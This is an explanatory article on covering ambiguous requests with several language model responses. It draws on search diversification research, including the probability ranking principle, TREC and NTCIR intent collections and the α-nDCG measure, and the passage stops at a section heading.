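# Covering ambiguous requests with several model responses, and what web search research teaches about it

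## One request, several intents

People who search the web or ask a language model a question tend to write little, and people who want different things can write the same few words. An *intent* is what a particular user wants when making a request. An *ambiguous* request has unrelated interpretations, and a user who wants one has no use for the others. A *faceted* request has one meaning but several aspects, and a user may want more than one. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2015), in *Search Result Diversification*, give the example of the query "bond", which could refer to a debt security, a string quartet or Ian Fleming's secret agent. The query "james bond" refers to the agent, but it's still unclear whether the user wants books, films or games.

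Such requests are common. In 2008 Mark Sanderson compared queries from a commercial search engine's log with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and the dictionary database WordNet, and found that over 16% of the sampled queries were ambiguous. A query that matches a disambiguation page could mean several things, but the people typing it may all mean the same one. However, studies of clicks and of users, which Santos and colleagues also review, produced about the same figure. Retrieval researchers had long ignored the problem. In *Ambiguous requests* (2007), Spärck-Jones, Robertson and Sanderson pointed out that experiments assumed a single information need behind each request, which experience with search engines contradicts.

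### Ranking pages and sampling responses

A search engine keeps an index that lists, for every word, the pages containing it. For each query, the engine scores the matching pages and sorts them by score. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive such a score from the probability that a page is relevant. They rewrite the probability as odds, apply Bayes' rule, and assume that words occur independently within relevant pages and within irrelevant ones. Taking logarithms then gives a sum of weights, one for each query word that the page contains, with larger weights for words more typical of relevant pages. BM25, a widely used scoring formula, comes from this line of work.

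Each step preserves the order of the pages but not their probabilities, which are hard to recover afterwards. This does no harm when only the order matters, but combining the chances of several pages requires the actual probabilities. Modern engines use many signals besides words. Google's guide to its ranking systems, for example, mentions links between pages and the freshness of their content, but the systems it describes still work mainly at the level of the individual page.

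A language model generates a response one token at a time, rather than sorting existing pages. A token is a word or part of a word. Given some text, which includes the user's request (the *prompt*), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the response. For example, after the opening "So long and thanks for", used in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

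Always picking the most probable token produces the same text every time, and rather dull text. Most systems therefore *sample*: they draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. A setting called *temperature*, written τ, controls how random the draw is. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out, a token x with original probability p(x) gets the new probability

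$$p_\tau(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while τ = 10 makes the four words nearly equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. A vocabulary contains many words that fit badly. Each is improbable, but together they come up often enough to produce odd sentences even at τ = 1, and a higher temperature makes them even more likely by flattening the probabilities.

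### The probability ranking principle

Page-by-page scoring is based on the *probability ranking principle*. Under this principle, a system serves its user as well as the available data permit if it orders items by their individual probabilities of relevance, highest first. The argument is that the expected number of relevant items among the top n is the sum of their probabilities, which is largest when they are the n most probable items.

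Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, accept that argument but deny that maximising the number of relevant results is always the right goal. Someone looking for a home page or a single fact needs only one good result. The query "Trojan horse", for example, may refer to malware or to the Trojan War. A search engine that rates malware as the more likely meaning can fill its whole first page with results about malware, which are then all wrong for the same reason if the user meant the war.

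Li (2010), in *Ranking in Information Retrieval*, attributes an older, numerical counter-example to W. S. Cooper. Suppose 150 users make the same request. Any one of documents 1 to 9 satisfies the same 100 users, and only document 10 satisfies the other 50. Documents 1 to 9 each have a probability of relevance of 2/3 and document 10 has 1/3, so the principle ranks document 10 last, and a third of the users have to go through nine useless documents to reach it. Moving document 10 to second place reduces that to one without making the other 100 users worse off, since document 1 has already satisfied them.

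Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, took up Cooper's challenge and argued that the main problem is that the principle considers each document independently of the rest. Three decades later, Robertson and Zaragoza still called the principle safe for an individual user, and noted that the counter-examples depend on probabilities over a population of users. This defence is sound, but it doesn't cover ambiguous requests, because many people type the same words and mean different things. Even for one person, the defence assumes that a document's relevance is independent of the other documents, which Robertson and Zaragoza concede is arguable. The assumption fails, for example, when a document is a second copy of a page the user has just read.

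### The Mercury example

This example and its numbers are invented. People send a language model the request "Tell me about Mercury". Half of them mean the planet, 30% the metal and 20% the Roman god. These fractions are the *intent shares*. The table gives the chance that each of six candidate responses satisfies a user with a given intent. The last column averages those chances, weighted by intent share.

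| Response | Planet (0.5) | Metal (0.3) | God (0.2) | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the planet | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B: a near copy of A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C: the metal | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 |
| D: the god | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| E: a brief overview of all three | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| F: Mercury outboard motors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the system may show a *response set* of three, meaning several responses to one request, together or in sequence. The probability ranking principle selects A, B and E. Treat the chances as independent once the intent is fixed. A planet user then goes away unsatisfied only if all three responses fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006. The metal and god users have only the overview. Over everyone, the share of satisfied users is

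$$0.5 \times 0.994 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.697$$

The set {A, C, D} does better, although two of its members rank below E:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.85$$

The 69.7% for {A, B, E} is too high because it assumes that each response satisfies users independently of the others. B is nearly a copy of A, so a user whom A doesn't satisfy probably won't be satisfied by B either. If B satisfies exactly the users that A satisfies, the figure falls to 67%.

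Which set is better depends on how many good responses a user needs. On average, {A, B, E} gives each user 1.3 satisfying responses and {A, C, D} only 0.85, so the principle's choice is correct by its own criterion. Chen and Karger account for this need with a family of measures called *k-call at n*, which equals 1 if at least k of the first n results are relevant and 0 otherwise. The percentages above are averages of 1-call at 3. Under 2-call at 3, which applies to users who need two good responses, {A, B, E} satisfies 44% of users and {A, C, D} satisfies none. One good explanation of Mercury is probably enough for most people, but someone collecting ideas for a story may well want ten.

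Finding the set with the best chance of containing at least one relevant item is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Chen and Karger therefore fill the list one place at a time, choosing each item on the assumption that all the earlier ones have failed. If A has failed, the chance that the user meant the planet drops from 50% to 9%, and C becomes the best choice for second place. The objective thus produces variety without an explicit instruction to vary the results. On standard test collections, this procedure found at least one relevant document more often than the principle did, and the difference was statistically significant.

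Wang and Zhu (2009), in *Portfolio Theory of Information Retrieval*, reach a similar conclusion using ideas from finance. An investor who buys only the shares with the highest expected returns does badly if those shares all fall together. Similarly, A and B both fail if the user did not mean the planet. Wang and Zhu's rule scores an item by its expected relevance, minus penalties for the uncertainty of that estimate and for the item's correlation with those already chosen. A single parameter sets how heavily risk counts, so a designer still has to decide how much average relevance to give up to reduce risk.

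### Novelty and diversity

The set {A, B, E} has two separate faults. B repeats A, and nothing in the set deals with the metal or the god at any length. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes *novelty*, the need to avoid redundancy, from *diversity*, the need to resolve ambiguity.

Clarke and colleagues argue for novelty using the query "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)" and six questions that a user might have about the company. Among the ten newspaper articles that a standard scoring formula ranked highest, two answer two questions each, and only one names the company's private island. Together these three articles cover five of the six questions, and none of the ten answers the remaining one. Sorting by the number of questions answered could leave the island article in sixth place, behind articles that repeat what the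 reader already knows, so Clarke and colleagues move it up to third.

Someone who searches for "UPS" to track a parcel has no interest in uninterruptible power supplies or the University of Puget Sound. In late 2007, a leading search engine's results for the query included, in this order, two United Parcel Service pages, a page on power supplies, another parcel page and the university's home page. Clarke and colleagues justify this order by considering which users are still reading. After two parcel pages, many parcel customers have found what they need, so people who want a power supply may now be the largest group left. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the group sizes are a guess, but their reasoning supports diverse results without treating variety as a goal in itself.

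Measures that score each document separately miss both faults. More than 17% of the documents in one large test collection of government web pages essentially duplicate others, and a list of identical copies of a relevant page could earn a high score. Google now filters out very similar pages and generally shows no more than two results from the same site. This would probably rule out B, but it wouldn't add results about the metal or the god, since pages about the planet can come from many different sites.

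Dissimilarity alone is not enough either. A procedure that selected only for it would choose Response F, on outboard motors, which resembles nothing else in the table but satisfies nobody.

### Different meanings, different preferences

Users who mean the same thing also want different responses. If two people ask whether to take a job far from an ageing parent, one may want advice that puts family duty first, while the other may want advice that starts from their own career. Users who ask about Mercury and mean the planet also want answers of different lengths, from two sentences to two pages.

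Coverage is calculated the same way for meanings and preferences, from the groups of users, their shares, and the chance that each response satisfies each group. Chen and Karger allow for both cases, mentioning subtopics of a query as well as users who judge the same results differently. In practice, preferences are harder to identify. A reader can tell from the text alone that response C is about the metal, but finding out which advice a person prefers usually means asking people. The table's zeros are also natural for meanings but not for preferences, since an account of the god is useless to an astronomer, while a response that is longer than someone likes still has some value.

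Context can sometimes show which meaning a user intends. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* gives the example of a search for "football", which is likely to bring up American football for a user in Chicago and the Premier League for a user in London. Location is much weaker evidence of what a person thinks they owe their parents.

### Four ways to reply

When context does not make the user's intent clear, a system can guess one intent, show a set of responses, write one response that lists the interpretations, or ask the user to clarify.

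In the Mercury example, the best single guess is A, which satisfies 45% of users. A set of three can reach 85%, but drawing three responses from a model may not produce the right three. Suppose a model writes about the planet, the metal and the god with probabilities equal to the intent shares. Under *independent sampling*, where the model draws each response without seeing the earlier ones, three responses cover all three meanings only 18% of the time (6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2). A higher temperature that made the three meanings equally likely would raise this to only 22%, and real models also tend to repeat themselves.

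A response that lists interpretations doesn't depend on chance in this way, because the model writes each part with the earlier parts in its context. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has a model give up to five interpretations, each with its own answer, and suggests that asking the user questions may suit requests with more interpretations than that. Listing interpretations makes the response longer. When the list has to be short, as in Response E, it reaches everybody but satisfies only 40%.

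Asking "the planet, the metal or the god?" would also satisfy 85% of the Mercury users if they all replied, because each would then get whichever of A, C or D they wanted. They would read one response instead of three but need an extra turn. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

Both listing and asking require the model to know the alternatives. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of who voiced the snake in the *Jungle Book*, which has a different answer for each of two films. Unless the model knows both films, it can't recognize that naming one actor leaves the user's intent unresolved, so it has no reason to list both answers or ask which film the user means.

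## How the TREC Web Track classified and collected intents

Researchers compare search systems on a *test collection*, which is a set of documents, a set of requests, and a record of which documents are relevant to each request. Anyone can run a new system on the same requests and score it without recruiting users. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, traces the method to experiments on library catalogues in the 1950s, when library users wrote detailed requests for a librarian to carry out. One request from a 1953 test concerns the pressure over the nose of a body of revolution, and it leaves little room for a second interpretation because it specifies the body's proportions, the angles of attack and the speed range.

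In a test published in 1956, two groups separately judged relevance for 98 requests, and their judgments differed considerably because they had interpreted the requests differently. Cleverdon, who built the influential Cranfield collections, responded by centralising the judgments in later work. This made scores consistent, but it treated a second interpretation as a source of error.

Later collections kept the assumption that each request expresses one need, which Spärck-Jones and colleagues criticised in 2007. A collection with no ambiguous requests can't test whether a search engine handles them. In *Ambiguous queries* (2008), Sanderson found that such queries were common and built a collection of them from existing material. Conventional systems couldn't handle these queries effectively, and accepted ideas about improving search didn't hold for them.

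However, the number of meanings a query has is a poor predictor of how much users differ in the results they choose. Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple Approaches to Analysing Query Diversity*, studied 14.9 million entries from a month of Microsoft's search logs. They measured *click entropy*, which is zero when every click goes to the same result and rises as clicks spread out. Among queries that consist of an ambiguous term, the number of senses had almost no correlation with click entropy (−0.02 for WordNet, 0.07 for Wikipedia). Users who typed "bank", a standard example of ambiguity, mostly clicked on a narrow range of results. For terms with one dominant meaning, the length of the Wikipedia article had a stronger correlation with click entropy (0.23), which suggests that broad subjects spread clicks more than multiple meanings do.

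Clough and colleagues also looked for users who reworded a query within a minute. Combining the two signs, they estimated that at least 9.5% to 16.2% of queries could benefit from diverse results, depending on the thresholds. The two signs mostly appeared in different queries, and neither directly shows that a query has several intents. For example, someone comparing ten reviews of one camera clicks on many results but has a single intent.

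### Three reasons to search

People can also mean the same thing by a query but want to do different things. Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* divides queries into three classes. Users make *navigational* queries to reach a particular site, *informational* queries to find information on one or more pages, and *transactional* queries to do something on the web, such as shop or download a file.

Broder estimated the size of each class in two ways, using the search engine AltaVista. A pop-up survey of its users in 2001 produced 3,190 valid answers, and Broder's team classified 400 queries from its log by hand.

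| Class | Survey | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% | 30% |

These figures are rough because only about a tenth of the users who saw the survey answered it, and Broder calls inferring intent from a query "usually a wild guess". Still, fewer than half of the queries were informational by both methods, whereas retrieval theory had been based on the assumption that every user was looking for information.

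The classes also differ in how many results a user needs. For the query "haaretz", the name of an Israeli newspaper, the right result is one of the newspaper's own sites, and a second good result adds almost nothing. An informational query such as "cars" can have many useful results, each containing something the others don't.

### From search logs to intents

TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a series of shared experiments in which organisers supply documents and requests, and research groups submit ranked results. In 2009 its Web Track introduced a *diversity task*, in which groups had to return a ranked list of pages that together covered a query completely without excessive repetition. The pages came from ClueWeb09, a collection of roughly a billion web pages from January and February 2009 (Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff, 2009, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*). Groups that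 couldn't handle that many could use a subset of about 50 million English pages.

The organisers sampled 200 queries from a commercial search engine's log for January 2009, favouring those of medium popularity. They considered very popular queries, such as "ebay", too navigational to be challenging, and very rare ones could identify the person searching. A program then looked for the intents behind each query in three steps:

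1. It found other queries that people tend to enter in the same session, and then repeated the search from those. "The current" led to "current newspaper" and on to "current newspaper nj", but also to "prairie home companion", which is off the subject.
2. It linked two queries if users had clicked on the same page after both, and discarded queries with no remaining connection. "Prairie home companion" dropped out here.
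3. It grouped the linked queries into clusters and summarised each cluster as a list of weighted words.

Staff at NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, used the clusters to write the intents, which TREC calls *subtopics*. For "the current" the program produced eight clusters and NIST wrote four intents. The words in the clusters suggest how they correspond:

| Typical words in the clusters | Intent |
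|---|---|
| radio, station, mpr, minnesota | Home page of The Current, a programme on Minnesota Public Radio |
| newspaper, nj, absecon; south, jersey; galloway | Home page of The Current newspaper in New Jersey |
| hartford; hartford, newspaper, obituaries | Home page of The Current newspaper in Hartford |
| san, antonio, magazine, events | Home page of The Current magazine in San Antonio |

The remaining cluster, with the words "newspaper", "articles" and "org", has no obvious intent. No intent in the list is about electric or ocean currents. That may accurately reflect what people want when they type "the current" into a search engine, but the method can only find intents that show up in how people reworded their queries or what they clicked. NIST also avoided strange and unusual interpretations, and meant each list to be representative rather than exhaustive.

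The logs also don't determine how finely to divide the intents. *TREC 2009 Web Track Guidelines* (Craswell, Clarke and Soboroff, 2009) lists eight intents for the example query "physical therapist". One of them combines three questions: what training a therapist needs, where to get it and how long it takes. A page that answered only those questions would cover one intent in eight, or 12.5%. If NIST had listed the questions separately, the same page would cover three in ten, or 30%.

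### Labels and judgments

TREC labelled each query as ambiguous or faceted. "The current" is ambiguous, because the organisers assumed that someone looking for the Minnesota radio programme has no interest in a Hartford newspaper. "Volvo" is faceted, because they assumed that a user who wants one of its intents may still be interested in others. Those intents are the company's home page, reviews of one car model, trucks for sale, dealers and parts.

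This assumption is doubtful for some faceted queries. A haulier who needs a truck probably doesn't want reviews of a family car. Similarly, the users who search for "physical therapist" include patients who want to know what treatment costs per hour and students who want to know what the job pays. The words have only one meaning, but the users form separate groups, much as they do for an ambiguous query.

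Each intent is also labeled "nav" for navigational or "inf" for informational. TREC had no label for transactional intents, so they had to go under one of these two. For example, *Overview of the TREC 2011 Web Track* (Clarke, Craswell and colleagues, 2011) lists ordering books or videos about adobe building as one intent for "adobe indian houses". That intent is labeled "nav", although it would be transactional in Broder's scheme.

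NIST's assessors decided separately for each intent whether a page satisfied it, yes or no. TREC also ran a traditional task on the same queries, with a single description of what the user wanted from each. For the query "the current", the description specifies the Minnesota radio programme. The New Jersey newspaper's home page satisfies one of the query's four intents in the diversity task, but could earn only the grade "not relevant, but reasonable" in the traditional task.

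A yes-or-no judgment works well for home pages but less well for Response E in the Mercury example, the brief overview that satisfies 40% of users whichever meaning they intend. An assessor would have to count it as covering all three meanings or none.

The first year's test set had 50 queries with three to eight intents each, 4.9 on average. Eighteen groups took part in the diversity task. The assessors found no relevant page for 18.1% of the intents, and only half the queries had a relevant page for every intent. The scoring program ignored intents without relevant pages, so systems were not penalized for failing to cover them.

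Clarke also submitted the queries to a major commercial search engine and kept only the results that were in the smaller collection. This list scored 0.369 on α-nDCG, a measure that discounts repetition, over the first ten results. The best official entry on the smaller collection scored 0.282, and no entry on the full collection scored above 0.316. The commercial engine may have scored higher because it was good at finding relevant pages, not because it was better at diversifying. Across the official entries, lists with more relevant pages also tended to cover more intents.

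By 2011 the organisers had moved to more obscure queries, which they expected to be less ambiguous. Participation in the track had fallen from 26 groups to 16. The organisers now judged every entry by both the traditional and the diversity criteria. The two sets of scores correlated, but some entries did clearly better on one than on the other, so the diversity criteria measured something that the traditional criteria did not.

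### Estimating how many people have each intent

TREC's lists don't show how common each intent is. One of the two 2009 measures averaged performance over the intents, weighting each equally. NIST had picked intents of roughly similar popularity, so equal weights are more reasonable for these queries than for requests in general.

In the Mercury example, weighting the three meanings equally changes which single response is best. With the true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, Response A, about the planet, satisfies 45% of users and the overview satisfies 40%. If each meaning counts for a third, Response A falls to 30% and the overview stays at 40%.

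NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart to TREC, tried to estimate the shares. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Overview of the NTCIR-9 INTENT Task*, describe a task with 100 Chinese and 100 Japanese queries. Participating groups first submitted lists of possible interpretations and aspects. The organisers pooled the top 20 from each list, and for each query one assessor grouped similar entries into intents. Ten assessors then voted on whether each intent was important. If intent j received v_j votes and there are n intents, its estimated share is

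$$p_j = \frac{v_j + 0.5}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(v_k + 0.5)}$$

The added 0.5 keeps every share above zero. If the planet, the metal and the god received 10, 8 and 5 votes, the estimated shares would be 43%, 35% and 22%, fairly close to the true shares.

However, the assessors voted on importance, not on how many people have an intent. If all ten consider all three meanings of Mercury important, each gets a third, whatever users want. The method also limits how unequal the shares can be. The organisers merged all intents without votes into one category, "others", so every intent listed separately had at least one vote. An intent with ten votes therefore gets at most seven times the share of any other separately listed intent (10.5 divided by 1.5). If 95% of people want one thing and 5% another, the true ratio is 19 to 1. The estimate can get close to that ratio only if the rarer intent gets no votes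 and is merged into "others".

The Chinese queries had 9.2 intents on average and the Japanese queries 10.9, about twice as many as in TREC. The two sets share some queries in translation. For one of these, "Mozart", the Chinese list has six intents, including "works by Mozart", while the Japanese list has 22, with separate entries for opera, *Don Giovanni*, *Figaro* and *The Magic Flute*. Chinese and Japanese users may well want different things, but a single assessor grouped the entries for each query, so part of the difference may come from how the two assessors chose to group them.

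NTCIR improved on TREC's yes-or-no judgments by having two assessors rate each page for each intent as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant. It then added the two ratings to get a score on a five-point scale, so broad pages could earn partial credit for many intents. One Japanese page covered 13 of the 21 intents behind its query.

### Intents written by a language model

TREC discontinued the Web Track after 2014. In *Understanding the User*, Anand, V and Leonhardt (2024) used GPT-4 to help produce DL-MIA, a similar but much smaller dataset. They started from 118 queries in two newer TREC test sets, for which assessors had already identified relevant passages. They gave GPT-4 each query with a selection of those passages and asked for five distinct intents of at most 15 words each. After merging near-duplicates and removing irrelevant or invented intents by hand, they found two or more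 intents for only 26 of the queries, with 69 intents in total.

Sixteen volunteers then matched passages to intents, and could add or rewrite intents. Their additions raised the total from 69 to 171. Anand and colleagues merged similar intents, such as "when to call 311" and "when to call 311 rather than 911", and dropped any passage-intent pair without at least two annotators. They ended with 24 queries and 69 intents, though not necessarily the original 69. These changes show how much the length of a list depends on the people who edit it.

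GPT-4 received only passages that assessors had already judged relevant, so it was unlikely to suggest a meaning those assessors hadn't considered or a need that no passage met. TREC's log-based method could find unmet needs, such as the 18.1% of intents without a relevant page. DL-MIA doesn't give the share of users with each intent, so we can't tell from it how many users a missing intent would affect.

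Anand and colleagues also tested whether searching for each intent separately improves coverage. BM25 scored 0.144 on α-nDCG over the first ten results with the original queries, and 0.250 when they merged the rankings from the separate searches. The second score is close to a best case because the searches used the same intents as the scoring, while a deployed system would have to guess the intents first.

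### Do the classes fit requests to language models?

The distinction between ambiguous and faceted requests also applies well to requests made to a model. "Tell me about Mercury" is ambiguous, while "Tell me about the planet Mercury" is faceted. The distinction helps in choosing a format, because one long response can cover several facets that the same reader may want, but most of a response covering three unrelated meanings is useless to each reader.

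Recent work on ambiguity in language models often studies requests similar to those in TREC's ambiguous class, such as the question about the snake in the *Jungle Book*. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* allows at most five interpretations, which is enough for the average TREC query but only about half of what the average NTCIR query would need.

Broder's classes fit requests to language models less well. Few people need a language model to reach a home page they already have in mind. Broder also limits informational queries to information that already exists in a static form, not a document created in response to the query, whereas a model creates every response. A request to write a wedding speech or suggest names for a boat doesn't fit comfortably into any of the three classes.

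None of these schemes has a class for tone, length, values or expertise. "What does a physical therapist do?" is a single intent in TREC's example, but a ten-year-old and a doctor who refers patients need different answers. TREC also assumes that a user with an informational intent doesn't care about the source as long as it is reliable, which excludes someone who wants marriage advice from a religious point of view. Search engine users can make such choices themselves by picking from pages by many authors, but someone who receives a single response from a model can't.

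Conversation logs could supply some of the missing intents. A follow-up such as "shorter, please" or "I meant the metal" serves the same purpose as a reworded search. Co-clicks are harder to replace, because two users rarely receive the same text and there is no shared page to link their requests. Relevance judgments are also harder to reuse, because each newly sampled response needs a new judgment, whereas an assessor's judgment of a ClueWeb09 page holds for every system that returns it.

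Preferences also combine, so the number of possible intents grows quickly. Suppose users of a writing assistant each want one of three tones, one of three lengths and one of three levels of expertise, and all 27 combinations are equally common. A set of three responses can include every tone, length and level once. This satisfies everyone who cares about only one of these features, a third of those who insist on two, and a ninth of those who insist on all three. A test that listed the nine options as separate intents would show full coverage for all three groups.

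Some open-ended requests, such as a request for story ideas, may have no intents to list beforehand because the person may not know what they want until they see it. A test can still use a sample of plausible intents, as TREC did, but it will undervalue good responses that serve other intents. In TREC's diversity task, a page that was relevant to the query as a whole could still earn nothing because it matched none of the listed intents. The problem is worse for story ideas, where the best response may serve an intent that nobody thought to list.

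## α-nDCG, a measure that discounts repetition

The simplest score to compute from a list of intents and a set of judgments is *intent recall*, the fraction of the intents that at least one result covers. It ignores the order of the results, and it gives no credit for a second page on an intent even if the first page was poor. Clarke and colleagues proposed α-nDCG, which accounts for both, and TREC used it in the first year of the diversity task. "nDCG" is short for *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, an older measure that adds up the value of the results, giving less weight to lower-ranked ones, and divides the total by the best total possible. The α determines how much another result on an already covered intent is worth.

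### From nuggets to gains

Clarke and colleagues describe what a user needs as a set of *nuggets*. A nugget can be a fact, the answer to a question, or any other yes-or-no property of a page, such as being a particular organisation's home page. A document is also a set of nuggets, and it is relevant if it contains at least one that the user needs. If there are m possible nuggets and they occur independently of one another, document d is relevant to need u with probability

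$$P(R=1 \mid u,d) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - P(n_i \in u)\,P(n_i \in d)\bigr)$$

The product is the probability that every nugget fails, either because the user doesn't need it or because the document doesn't contain it.

Both probabilities on the right need values. For the document probability, an assessor decides whether d contains nugget i, and J(d, i) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Assessors make mistakes, so a "yes" sets P(nᵢ ∈ d) to α, the chance that a positive judgment is right, rather than to 1. A "no" sets it to 0, as if negative judgments were never wrong, which Clarke and colleagues call a crude approximation. For the user probability, they give every nugget the same value γ when nothing is known about what users want.

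Now suppose that assessors have found nugget i in r of the documents higher up the list. The user still lacks the nugget only if all r judgments were wrong, which has probability (1 − α)^r. The chance that the user still needs it therefore falls from γ to γ(1 − α)^r. Putting this into the formula, multiplying out the product, and dropping both the terms that involve several nuggets at once and the constant γα leaves the *gain* of the document at rank k:

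$$G[k] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} J(d_k,i)\,(1-\alpha)^{r_{i,k-1}}$$

Here r_{i,k−1} is the number of earlier documents that contain nugget i. At α = 0.5, a document earns 1 for each new nugget, 1/2 for each nugget found in one earlier document, and 1/4 for each found in two. Repeats earn nothing at α = 1 and as much as the first mention at α = 0, so at α = 0 the measure becomes ordinary nDCG with the number of nuggets as the document's grade.

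### The cruise line example

α-nDCG then divides each gain by log₂(1 + k) to reflect the effort of reading down to rank k. The divisor is 1 at the first rank, 1.58 at the second and 2 at the third. Finally, it divides the running total by the running total for an ideal ordering.

Clarke and colleagues apply this to the newspaper articles about Norwegian Cruise Lines, with α = 0.5. In BM25's order, the first article answers two questions. The next two only repeat one of those answers, about which company tried to take over the cruise line. The fourth answers nothing, and the fifth answers two new questions. The ideal order moves the fifth article to second place and puts the article that names the private island third. Clarke and colleagues calculate the scores for the first three ranks, and the same arithmetic gives the scores for the next two.

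| Rank | Gain, BM25 order | Discounted total | Gain, ideal order | Discounted total | α-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.000 | 2 | 2.000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.315 | 2 | 3.262 | 0.710 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.440 | 1 | 3.762 | 0.649 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.440 | 0.5 | 3.977 | 0.614 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.214 | 0.5 | 4.171 | 0.771 |

The score depends on where the list stops. It falls while the articles repeat each other and rises again when the fifth one covers something new.

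Finding the ideal order is NP-hard. Clarke and colleagues show this using the known hard problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. If each point is a document and each link is a nugget that two documents share, an ideal ranking at α = 1 solves that problem. In practice, they build the ideal order greedily, adding the document with the highest gain at each step. A system whose ranking beats the greedy order gets the same score as an ideal ranking.

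### A test on 75 question series

To try out the measure, Clarke and colleagues adapted TREC's 2006 question-answering test, which has 75 series of questions, each about a single subject. They used each subject as a query and the answers to its questions as nuggets, averaging 17 per query. The official judgments were incomplete, so they added text patterns that pick out likely answers. On the documents with official judgments, the patterns found 99% of the answers, but only 36% of the matches were correct. This suggests an α of 0.36 for this collection.

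They then tested *pseudo-relevance feedback*, a standard way to improve search results. The system runs a query, assumes that the top results are relevant, adds words typical of those results to the query and searches again. The extra words bring in more pages like the ones already at the top, so Clarke and colleagues suspected that the method reduces novelty. They compared plain BM25 with two versions of feedback. At α = 0 both versions improved the scores, and the improvement was statistically significant at most ranks. At α = 0.5 there was no improvement. At higher values the scores were lower with feedback, but not significantly.

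The paper's introduction describes this as the opposite of the usual improvement, but that overstates the result, because the data only show the improvement disappearing. Still, a search engineer who would adopt feedback based on ordinary nDCG would see no reason to if they used α-nDCG with α set to 0.5.

### How large should α be?

TREC set α to 0.5. In the original derivation, this value means that half of all positive judgments are wrong, but other researchers came to interpret it differently as they adopted the setting. *Efficient Diversification of Web Search Results* (2011), for example, explains it as giving equal weight to relevance and diversity, although the formula contains no such pair of weights.

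Leelanupab, Zuccon and Jose (2011), in *A Query-Basis Approach to Parametrizing Novelty-Biased Cumulative Gain*, found that with α set to 0.5, the measure can favour systems that repeat intents over systems that add new ones. Suppose a query has five intents and the first page covers four of them. Under the gain formula, a second page that repeats all four scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, while a page that covers only the fifth intent scores 1. The page with the new intent scores higher only if α is above 0.75. If the query has n intents and the first page covers all but one, α must be above 1 − 1/(n − 1), so no single value below 1 prevents this problem for every query.

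Leelanupab and colleagues therefore propose a safe threshold for each query. *A comprehensive analysis of parameter settings for novelty-biased cumulative gain* (2012) tests such thresholds on real rankings from TREC 2009 and 2010, and reports that the measure became more intuitive and still distinguished between systems just as well.

The lower value, 0.5, would make sense if half of all positive judgments really were wrong. The first page would then satisfy only half of the people with each of its four intents. The repeating page would satisfy half of the rest, which is a quarter of each group and adds up to one whole group. The new page would satisfy only half of one group, so the repeating page would be the better choice. But if 90% of positive judgments are right, the repeating page adds 0.36 of a group (4 × 0.1 × 0.9) and the new page adds 0.9. The problem with 0.5 is thus that it is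 a pessimistic estimate of how reliable judgments are. A value close to 1 has a different drawback, because a second good page on an intent then adds almost nothing to the score, although it may contain different details or make the reader more confident that the first was correct.

### Independent nuggets and equal weights

Clarke and colleagues concede that their independence assumption fails when a query has unrelated meanings. For example, someone who wants to track a parcel is less likely than others to want facts about power supplies. They also point out that a rare meaning with many nuggets could get more credit than a popular meaning with few.

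However, this objection weakens the derivation more than the final formula. TREC treats each intent as one nugget, so a rare meaning can't gain credit by being split into many. If every user also has exactly one of n equally common intents, the chance that page k is the first to satisfy a random user is exactly the sum of α(1 − α)^r / n over the intents it covers. This is the gain formula apart from a constant, so the sum is exact for ambiguous requests, though it was only an approximation for independent nuggets. It's less accurate for faceted requests. If a user wants three facets and α is 0.5, a page that covers all three has an 87.5% chance of containing something useful, but the sum is 150% before the constant is dropped.

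Equal weights are a more serious weakness. In the Mercury example, the set {A, C, D} gets a perfect score in any order, even with the god first and the planet last, although half the users want the planet. Clarke and colleagues' framework allows a different probability for each nugget, and multiplying each term by the intent share would be simple. They used equal values as the default for when nobody knows the shares, as was the case at TREC.

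*An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics* (Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz, 2018) lists ten conditions that a good measure should meet and checks existing measures against them. α-nDCG fails four, including the one on intent weights and one on how well earlier results covered an intent. Suppose the first response explains the planet thoroughly and gives the metal one vague sentence. A second response about the metal would then help users who want the metal much more than a second response about the planet would help users who want the planet. α-nDCG counts both intents as covered once, so it discounts both second responses equally.

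### ERR-IA

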